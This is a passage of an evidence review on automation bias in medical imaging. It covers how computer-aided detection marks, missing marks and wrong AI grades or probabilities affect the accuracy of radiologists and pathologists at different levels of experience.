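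The choice of cases limits the conclusion further. Half of the women had cancer, far more than in routine screening, and CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers. The readers knew the software from the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers without any marks. Nobody told them that it would do much worse this time. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. Their trust in a blank printout had been fairly well founded until then, and Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of marks might be rational. The experiment gives good reason to think that the absence of marks can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how many cancers radiologists miss for this reason in a real clinic.

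A study led by Stephen Taplin, then at the Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, gives stronger evidence of an effect because the same radiologists read the same films with and without CAD. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. Among women who developed cancer within a year, sensitivity for cancers that CAD marked was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For cancers that CAD didn't mark, it fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. This set also had a high share of cancers, but differences between groups of readers can't explain the result. The fall of about 7 points is probably a better guide to the effect of a missing mark than the 25-point difference in the London comparison.

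Without CAD, radiologists found more than four in five of the cancers that CAD marked, but fewer than two in five of those it left unmarked. CAD therefore mostly marked cancers that radiologists would have found anyway and missed the ones for which they most needed help.

A missing mark could cause an omission error in at least two ways. A radiologist might stop searching a film too soon because it has no marks, or might notice a doubtful spot and decide it is harmless because CAD did not mark it. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined 2,889 paper reports from the earlier British trial, on which readers had drawn each area that caught their attention and rated how suspicious it was. Readers were less likely to report a cancerous area with CAD than without it if the software had not marked the area, and more likely if it had.

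The two explanations can't be fully separated using the reports, because a reader who saw a spot and dismissed it might have left no record. Simple counts of recalled cancers can also be misleading. In the 45 cases that at least one reader had missed, about 13.5% of recalls were based on a harmless area rather than the cancer.

### Marks on healthy tissue

CAD also caused errors of commission, because nearly all of its marks were false. Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% improvement in sensitivity. At that rate, a radiologist who would otherwise find 4 or 5 cancers in every 1,000 women would find about one more, but would have to reject between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so.

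In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of CAD's marks. But CAD makes so many marks that even a low error rate can lead to many unnecessary recalls. If 1,000 women have 3,000 false marks between them, and radiologists wrongly act on 1% of these, as many as 30 healthy women will be recalled. That would be enough to account for the entire three-percentage-point fall in specificity in Fenton's first study.

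The marks may also have made some radiologists more willing to recall women in general. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers found only after a screening mammogram had been read as normal. CAD marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases but marked the site of only 16 of the 31 cancers. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy cases recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more people overall.

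Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes. Its measure of ability, d′, is the difference between the two recall rates after each has been converted to a position on a normal curve. For these radiologists, d′ was about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. They could have had almost the same results without the software by recalling more people, with no change in their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

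In the London and Seattle experiments, by contrast, specificity was slightly higher with CAD, so there were fewer false alarms, although the difference in London could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the absence of marks reassured readers about healthy women as well as about women with cancer. Many false marks therefore don't always lead to more recalls, and the result may depend on how much readers trust the marks and what they stand to lose by ignoring one.

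False marks can also make a radiologist ignore the correct ones, an example of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley blamed on false alarms. Nishikawa and colleagues say that radiologists have trouble trusting CAD because it so rarely finds a cancer they missed, according to *AJR*, Health Imaging's account of their study. If CAD correctly marks one such cancer in every 1,000 mammograms, and the radiologist recognizes only a third of these marks as correct, the radiologist will notice CAD catching a missed cancer about once in 3,000 mammograms. Many of the radiologists in Fenton's first study read fewer than 2,000 a year.

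### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

An average can hide benefit to some people and harm to others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for both effects in the data from the British trial of 50 readers. They measured how difficult each of the 60 cancers was by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy cases recalled, so a perfect reader would score 1 and a reader who recalled people at random would score 0. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

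The researchers then used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a patient with a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, though the one for the skilled readers was wide, from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

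This fits what the other experiments found about missing marks. Highly skilled readers gain little from a mark on an obvious cancer, but can become much less accurate if they defer to software that misses subtle ones. Less skilled readers overlook more cancers that the marks can help them catch, and may have missed the subtle ones anyway.

The evidence that computer-aided detection harmed skilled readers is thin, however. Six readers and 15 cancers give only 90 pairs of decisions, so a drop of 14.5 points is a net loss of about 13 correct recalls. The benefit to the other 44 readers was small per person but came to about 32 extra correct recalls over 1,980 pairs. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for "skilled" and "difficult" after looking at the pattern in the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

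Some of the harm could also be a statistical illusion. Povyakalo and colleagues picked out the best readers by their scores without CAD. Some of those readers had probably been lucky in that session, so their scores would tend to fall in another session even if CAD had no effect on them. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because skill scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity in the session without CAD. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so that check doesn't settle the question. A much better test would use a new group of readers whose skill had been measured beforehand on different films.

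### The evidence in CAD's favour

Several studies in working clinics found that CAD helped. In *Screening mammograms (2006)*, radiologists recorded their decision on each of 21,349 mammograms before looking at the CAD marks. They found 105 cancers unaided and eight more after seeing the marks, an increase of 7.6%, while the recall rate rose by about one percentage point to 10.8%. An earlier study of the same kind, summarized in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, also found eight extra cancers, but radiologists had found only 41 without CAD, so the increase was 19.5%.

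This design can show that the marks draw attention to cancers a radiologist has just overlooked, but it is poorly suited to detecting harm. Radiologists have already recorded a decision and are told not to withdraw a recall because a mark is missing, so the second look can add detections but rarely remove one. If radiologists search less thoroughly the first time because they know the marks are coming, the design will even credit CAD with cancers they would have found without it.

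The best-known result in favour of CAD avoids this problem by comparing it with a second human reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography (2008)* reports a trial, led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, that tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as the two people who normally read each screening mammogram in Britain. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same films for nearly all of the women.

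Of the 227 cancers in the group that had both kinds of reading, the pairs of readers found 199 and the single readers with CAD found 198. Both methods found 170 of the cancers, double reading found 29 that single reading with CAD missed, and single reading with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. The single readers recalled slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

Previous research had found that a second reader raises the number of cancers detected by 4% to 14%. If that was true in this trial, CAD must have improved the single readers' detection by a similar amount. But the trial can't confirm this directly because it had no group in which one person read without CAD. It is good evidence that a health service could replace a second reader with CAD if it accepted some extra recalls. It is weaker evidence on whether to add CAD in American clinics, where one reader was already the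 norm.

Other research found no effect in either direction. Lehman and colleagues describe a large reader study, based on images from the American digital mammography trial DMIST, in which CAD made no difference to radiologists' interpretations. The study's researchers concluded that the marks hadn't influenced radiologists overall. They may be right, but an average effect of zero doesn't prove it. The British trial of 50 readers also had an average effect near zero, yet Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 analysis found that marks made readers more likely to report cancerous areas, missing marks made them less likely to, and false marks made them more suspicious of harmless areas. A full analysis of the DMIST readers' decisions could reveal a similar balance of gains and losses.

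In a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly increasing the number of cancers found. To explain why some trials had better results, Fenton told Yee that radiologists in everyday practice may use the software less strictly than those following a study protocol. In a trial, the radiologist has to examine the film and record an opinion before looking at the software's marks. In a busy clinic, unless the software hides the marks until the radiologist has done this, the radiologist can look at them first and search mainly the marked areas.

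## Do wrong suggestions from newer medical AI still mislead experts?

Wrong suggestions from newer medical AI still mislead experts, including radiologists with more than ten years of experience, though beginners are misled more often. In most of the studies that measured both the effect of wrong suggestions and overall accuracy, doctors were more accurate with AI than without it.

Older CAD marked places on a film for the radiologist to judge. Newer programs often suggest a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a grade of suspicion, so researchers can check directly whether a doctor adopts a wrong one.

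### A simulated AI for grading mammograms

Much of the later work builds on *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with a program that displayed a suggested grade. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading mammograms, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The program was a sham that showed grades the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

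| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than six of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, on average.

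However, the gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that nobody read the mammograms without the program, so the gaps compare accuracy on images with right suggestions to accuracy on images with wrong ones. The right suggestions presumably raised accuracy. If the beginners would have scored 60% on their own, for example, their 60-point gap would include a 20-point gain from right suggestions and a 40-point loss from wrong ones.

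Simulating the AI let the researchers control its errors exactly, but a real program may make mistakes on different images. If it errs mostly on unclear ones, experts will find its mistakes harder to catch than simulated mistakes on clear images. On the other hand, radiologists may be less careful in an experiment because they know that no patient will be harmed.

The program's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it just before its error rate rose to 30%. This resembles a clinic whose AI gets worse after a software update more than one whose AI has always made the same small share of errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser raises the danger of AI getting worse after an update.

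The error rate also has a large effect on overall accuracy. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the beginners' accuracy across the 40 mammograms works out to about 62%. It would be about 77% if they reacted the same way to a program that was wrong 5% of the time, but people may be even less watchful when errors are rare. The beginners probably noticed few of the program's mistakes. About a quarter of its 50 suggestions were wrong, yet the beginners typically rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10.

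A later experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, used subtler errors. A team led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan took a real AI's grades for 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one category. When the six breast radiologists in the study saw the AI's grade before forming their own, they followed the altered grade in 36% of cases. When they gave their own grade first, they changed a right answer to the altered one in 34% of cases, so grading first gave them little protection.

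Some of the errors in the first condition may have been coincidences, since the radiologists also made mistakes without AI. Coincidence is less likely in the second condition, where they changed their answers after seeing the AI's grade.

Wrong advice from a colleague may mislead people just as easily as wrong advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label.

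### What experience protects against

Experience protects most against false alarms. When the sham program suggested too high a grade, the beginners scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, while the very experienced radiologists scored 1.2.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a similar difference using a real AI program. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Beforehand, the researchers showed the radiologists five scans on which the AI was right and told them to look at the AI's marks before examining the original images.

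The three least experienced readers, all residents, were certain that the falsely marked spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI and 9 times without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The readers in between were certain 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

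The residents also benefited most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, whereas the other two groups found nearly every aneurysm without help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the same pattern in other studies, where junior doctors gained most from correct alerts and were most easily misled by incorrect ones. But Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level, so one unusual reader could have changed their results considerably.

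The researchers chose the scans based on what the AI had marked, so their study provides little evidence about aneurysms the AI misses. Many of the radiologists showed little concern about such misses because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything.

Experience may protect readers much less when a program misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's program. On the 14 cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases it had falsely marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not lead to more recalls.

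Eye tracking showed a small change in how the readers searched. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity on its own, so the readers may also have seen some of the cancers but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

Another possible reason is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone. They all read without AI first, and in the second round they recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with cancer. If the medians are converted to odds, as for the London CAD experiment, the odds of recall in the second round were roughly 0.42 times as high as in the first for the healthy cases and 0.26 times as high for the missed cancers, so general reluctance could account for up to about two-thirds of the fall on missed cancers. But it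 may account for less, because the program's marks also carried suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured readers about the healthy women.

Experienced doctors can also be too quick to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. This could be one reason experienced doctors sometimes benefit less from AI. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies that found signs of a smaller benefit for experienced clinicians, although the results were inconsistent.

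Training in how AI works does not reliably prevent errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that compared wrong and error-free advice from a language model. All the physicians had training in AI, but the wrong advice still misled them, according to Sánchez.

### Experts under time pressure

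In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts follow AI more when they are short of time. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The researchers used the 25% minimum for one such test as their cut-off. The experts first judged the images without AI. Two weeks later, they judged them again with estimates from a real AI program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

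The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the cut-off moved to the wrong side, in line with the AI's wrong estimate. An expert moved from the wrong side to the right side in only 29. An AI can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still introduce more errors than it corrects in the yes-or-no decisions that depend on them.

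The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the experts followed its wrong suggestions at a higher rate than 7%. But estimates made by eye vary, and some of the 38 might have crossed the cut-off on a second look even without AI.

Time pressure didn't make these spoiled decisions more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points off, compared with 19), but with so few decisions this difference could easily be due to chance.

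There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI in general with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (copying it), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pressure in real laboratories usually comes from heavy caseloads, which may affect people differently from a timer.

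Participants' reliance on the AI was about 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience. Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers had relied on the AI more. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the answer independently.

### How AI can help on average and still mislead

In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) used a consecutive series of cases, which is closer to ordinary practice than a set with extra AI errors. Three resident doctors read 1,672 sets of X-rays of children with suspected fractures and recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's marks. After seeing the marks, they corrected 4.1% of their diagnoses and changed 1.5% from right to wrong, which raised their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points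 to 90.1%. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, about as often as the residents without it, so the combination did better than either.

Since the AI was wrong in about 13% of cases, roughly one in nine of its mistakes led a resident to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one. That rate is far lower than in Pesapane's experiment, possibly because many X-rays in an ordinary series are easy to read. The residents had low confidence in the diagnoses they later changed, which suggests that the AI mostly swayed them when they were already unsure. However, they were reading old X-rays for a study, without the interruptions or responsibility of treating children.

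Whether AI helps on average depends on how often it is wrong and how much its right and wrong suggestions change doctors' accuracy. The break-even formula for confident errors applies here too. If "gain" is the rise in a doctor's accuracy when the AI is right and "loss" is the fall when it is wrong, the AI helps as long as the share of cases it gets wrong is below gain / (gain + loss).

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. Their overall gain was 4.4 points, which implies that the AI was wrong in about 38% of cases. If students kept reacting in the same way, the AI would raise their average accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 58% of cases. An AI could therefore improve accuracy on average while making students noticeably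 worse on the cases it got wrong.

AI can both help and mislead practising doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions more accurately with a language model (82.6%) than without one (70.8%). But when physicians had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

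In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This focus saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but it could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the AI did not mark.

The Swedish MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI support had a net benefit in one large screening programme. Sánchez reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 5.0 with standard reading, while the reading workload fell by 44%. But these totals don't measure how many cancers the readers missed because the AI had reassured them, so the trial doesn't rule out automation bias.

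### When the AI's wrong answer came with a warning

Telling doctors when the AI is unsure might help prevent these errors. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America about the experiment with the sham program, suggests showing the probability of each AI output as one safeguard.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, studied a program with a similar display. Eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 slides of larynx tissue, once with AI and once without it. The program showed its diagnosis, a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. The pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% without AI to 89% with it.

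The pathologists still missed cancer in 35 of the 312 AI-assisted readings of cancer slides. The AI was also wrong in 19 of these. All 19 involved the same six slides, and the AI had given low confidence to its answer on every one, but this didn't prevent the errors. In five of the readings, the pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer without AI.

Less experienced pathologists followed the AI to diagnoses far from the correct one, such as healthy tissue. Two head and neck specialists also missed cancers on these slides but came closer, diagnosing a severe precancerous change. In 15 other readings, the pathologist chose the precancerous diagnosis even though the AI had correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence.

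Nobody in the study saw the AI's diagnosis without its confidence score, so the low-confidence labels may have prevented other errors that these counts don't include. In the fracture study, the software put a question mark beside doubtful findings, and 90% of its false alarms had low confidence. This may help explain why the software turned so few correct diagnoses into wrong ones, but the researchers also didn't test the same findings without the question marks.

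Other signs of reliability, such as citations, can also persuade experts. In the study of 46 physicians, those who had answered incorrectly on their own adopted the language model's right answer 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. Those who had answered correctly on their own resisted the model's wrong answer 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it didn't. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

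## What changes when doctors see a probability instead of a mark?

Doctors who see an AI's probability of disease shift their own estimates towards it, but in the largest experiment on this, this didn't make them more accurate on average. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's marks or verdict without a number, so the experiment can't show whether a probability works better than a mark.

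Most other medical studies have the same gap. They also tend to show doctors a probability of disease rather than a probability that the AI is right, so the doctors have to work out the AI's confidence themselves.

### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI, an academic program from 2019 called CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several conditions, such as 70% for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). These were probabilities of disease, so predictions near 50% were the least certain.

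The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI lacked. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

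Most of the radiologists (159) each read X-rays from 60 different patients, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, a radiologist's judgements of the same X-ray can be compared with and without the AI.

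For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The specialists judged every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

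By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it. Its AUC was 0.85, and a formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Their error was the gap between the probability they gave and the right answer, counted as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and adding the AI changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so a benefit of more than about 2% of the original error is unlikely. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4%.

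When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were about 18% closer to them. They also took about 4% longer per patient.

The AI's advantage over the radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as the right answer. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the specialists', the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The finding that the AI brought no large average benefit is more robust. Across six alternative analyses, the AI's effect ranged from reducing the error by 0.006 to increasing it by 0.019.

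### When the probabilities helped and when they hurt

The average effect was close to zero because gains on some X-rays cancelled losses on others. When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, the radiologists' error fell. When the probability was roughly 20% to 60%, their error rose and they made more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up. Few patients received very high probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident positive predictions.

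This result is discouraging for confidence displays, which are supposed to make overseers rely on their own judgement when the AI is unsure. If the radiologists had ignored every prediction near 50%, they would have done no worse on those X-rays than without the AI.

The measure of error exaggerates the harm somewhat, because it can score an accurate probability as worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have the condition. A radiologist who reports 30% for all of them has an average gap of 0.42 between the reported probability and the true answer (0 or 1), while one who reports 10% has a gap of only 0.34. A radiologist who correctly learned from the AI that a case was doubtful could therefore score worse. But the radiologists' yes-or-no decisions also got worse in the middle range, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

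Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the X-rays by what the radiologist had thought without the AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This pattern is harder to interpret because a radiologist's estimates vary with or without an AI. A radiologist who gives a healthy patient a 2% chance of disease one day might say 8% on another, so the most confident correct answers will tend to look worse on any second reading. Grouping by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the harm from uncertain predictions is the more trustworthy finding.

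### How radiologists weighed the AI against their own reading

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. It works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds with AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds without AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who used all the information correctly would give a weight of 1 both to this evidence (b) and to their own reading (d). The radiologists gave the AI far less weight (an estimated b of 0.26) than their own reading (an estimated d of 0.88).

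For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, then sees an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by ten. The correct new probability is 71%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist would move only to about 35%.

The researchers call giving the AI too little weight "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" only for people who give the AI more weight than their own judgment. That is narrower than the usual meaning, which is following automated advice instead of checking. Radiologists who give an AI too little weight on average can still abandon a correct answer because of its advice, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled experts.

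Neglect alone also can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because a person who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up better off. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. If both are based on the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds less information than it seems to, and giving it full weight means counting the shadow twice.

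Double counting can even push an estimate the wrong way. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates, though on average they should have lowered them. The specialists found these conditions in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease. But a radiologist who has already noticed the shadow may have an estimate above 30%, and the AI's lower prediction based on the same shadow may then be a reason to reduce it.

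The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by what double counting would do to them:

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares of the assessments, these changes add up to about +0.002, which matches the near-zero average. Smaller losses on three quarters of the assessments roughly cancelled out a large improvement on the other quarter.

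The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists favoured their own reading. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for miscalibration, the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. Both are well below 1, so the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight, but the results no longer clearly show that they favoured their own reading. The model with double counting fitted better than the alternatives before and after the correction, although none of the models fitted well after it.

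Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how the radiologists behaved. For airspace opacity, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give most of the others to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. Very few cases went to a radiologist who did see it. The calculation counted a missed condition as about twice as bad as a false alarm, in line with the radiologists' own choices, so scoring extra caution as error doesn't fully explain the harm from uncertain predictions.

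This policy uses the AI's confidence to route cases and rarely displays it. It might work less well in practice, because a radiologist who knows the rule will realize that a hidden prediction means the case is difficult. Agarwal and Moehring studied such effects with the economist Alexander Wolitzky in a later fact-checking experiment.

### When a wrong risk estimate changes the treatment

A probability of disease bears directly on what to do for the patient, so it could affect that decision even when the doctor reads the findings correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 20 radiology residents. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. The residents read each case as text, without images, along with an estimated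 percentage risk of malignancy and a sentence giving the AI's interpretation.

Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with a wrong estimate, typically about 41 percentage points away from the suitable one. Each resident saw only one version of a case. The study therefore compared suitable estimates with wrong ones and had no condition without an estimate.

The residents gave each case a BI-RADS category and chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. They chose the correct management 84.0% of the time with suitable estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Their categories were correct 72.7% of the time with suitable estimates and 62.0% with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of the drop in correct management was among residents in their first three years, who chose correctly 77.3% of the time with suitable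 estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Residents in their last two years chose correctly 90.7% of the time with suitable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

Residents who put a case in the right category still chose the management that fitted the AI's wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents think independently when they classify findings by a standard scheme but hand responsibility to the AI when they decide how to manage the patient. Following the AI's number may reassure them. Fear of missing a cancer could also lead a resident to order a biopsy after a high estimate, even if the findings look harmless.

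Another, simpler explanation is that BI-RADS sets out which features belong in which category, so a written description of the findings largely determines the category. The choice of management depends more on how likely cancer is, which the AI's number is supposed to show. The number may therefore seem irrelevant to residents when they assign a category but decisive when they choose management.

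The residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4 for the suitable ones, so some of them probably followed estimates they already doubted.

However, the study's totals undermine its claim that management was more vulnerable than classification. The researchers report that residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. But in the 150 evaluations with wrong estimates, residents chose the right category 93 times and the right management 101 times, so they must have combined a wrong category with the right management eight more times than the reverse. If 19.4% of the 93 correct classifications, or 18 cases, came with the wrong management, the opposite mismatch happened at least 26 times, or in 17% of evaluations.

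The researchers also give no comparable figure for suitable estimates, so some of the 18 mismatches may be ordinary mistakes. The result still suggests that a correct classification doesn't guarantee a correct decision, so a study that records only the classification could miss some of the harm from a wrong number.

### Suspicion levels and other formats

A graded label can change how sure doctors feel without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents graded 112 mammography examinations without AI. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same examinations with their earlier answers and the output of a commercial program. The program marked suspicious areas and rated each breast as having no findings or low, medium or high suspicion. These levels describe the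 suspicion of disease, not the program's reliability.

The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. In another 14.6% they kept the category and changed only their confidence, usually upwards. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, who discuss this study, the residents attributed 83.4% of these confidence-only changes to trust in the AI rather than to anything they had seen on a second look. An overseer's growing confidence may therefore reflect little more than the AI's confidence.

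The AI-assisted readings were also closer to the experts' opinion. The residents recognized 82.3% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. But the levels always appeared together with the marks, so it's unclear which of them helped. The study also had no one take a second look without the AI, and a second look alone might have improved the readings.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Philipp Tschandl and colleagues compared display formats and found that clinicians benefited more from seeing a probability for each possible diagnosis than from seeing similar images with known diagnoses. Faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

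The percentages in that study were again probabilities of disease. The similar images came without percentages and also left clinicians to draw their own conclusions. The comparison therefore favours one kind of help over the other, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding a number to the same diagnosis.

### A display of the AI's reliability

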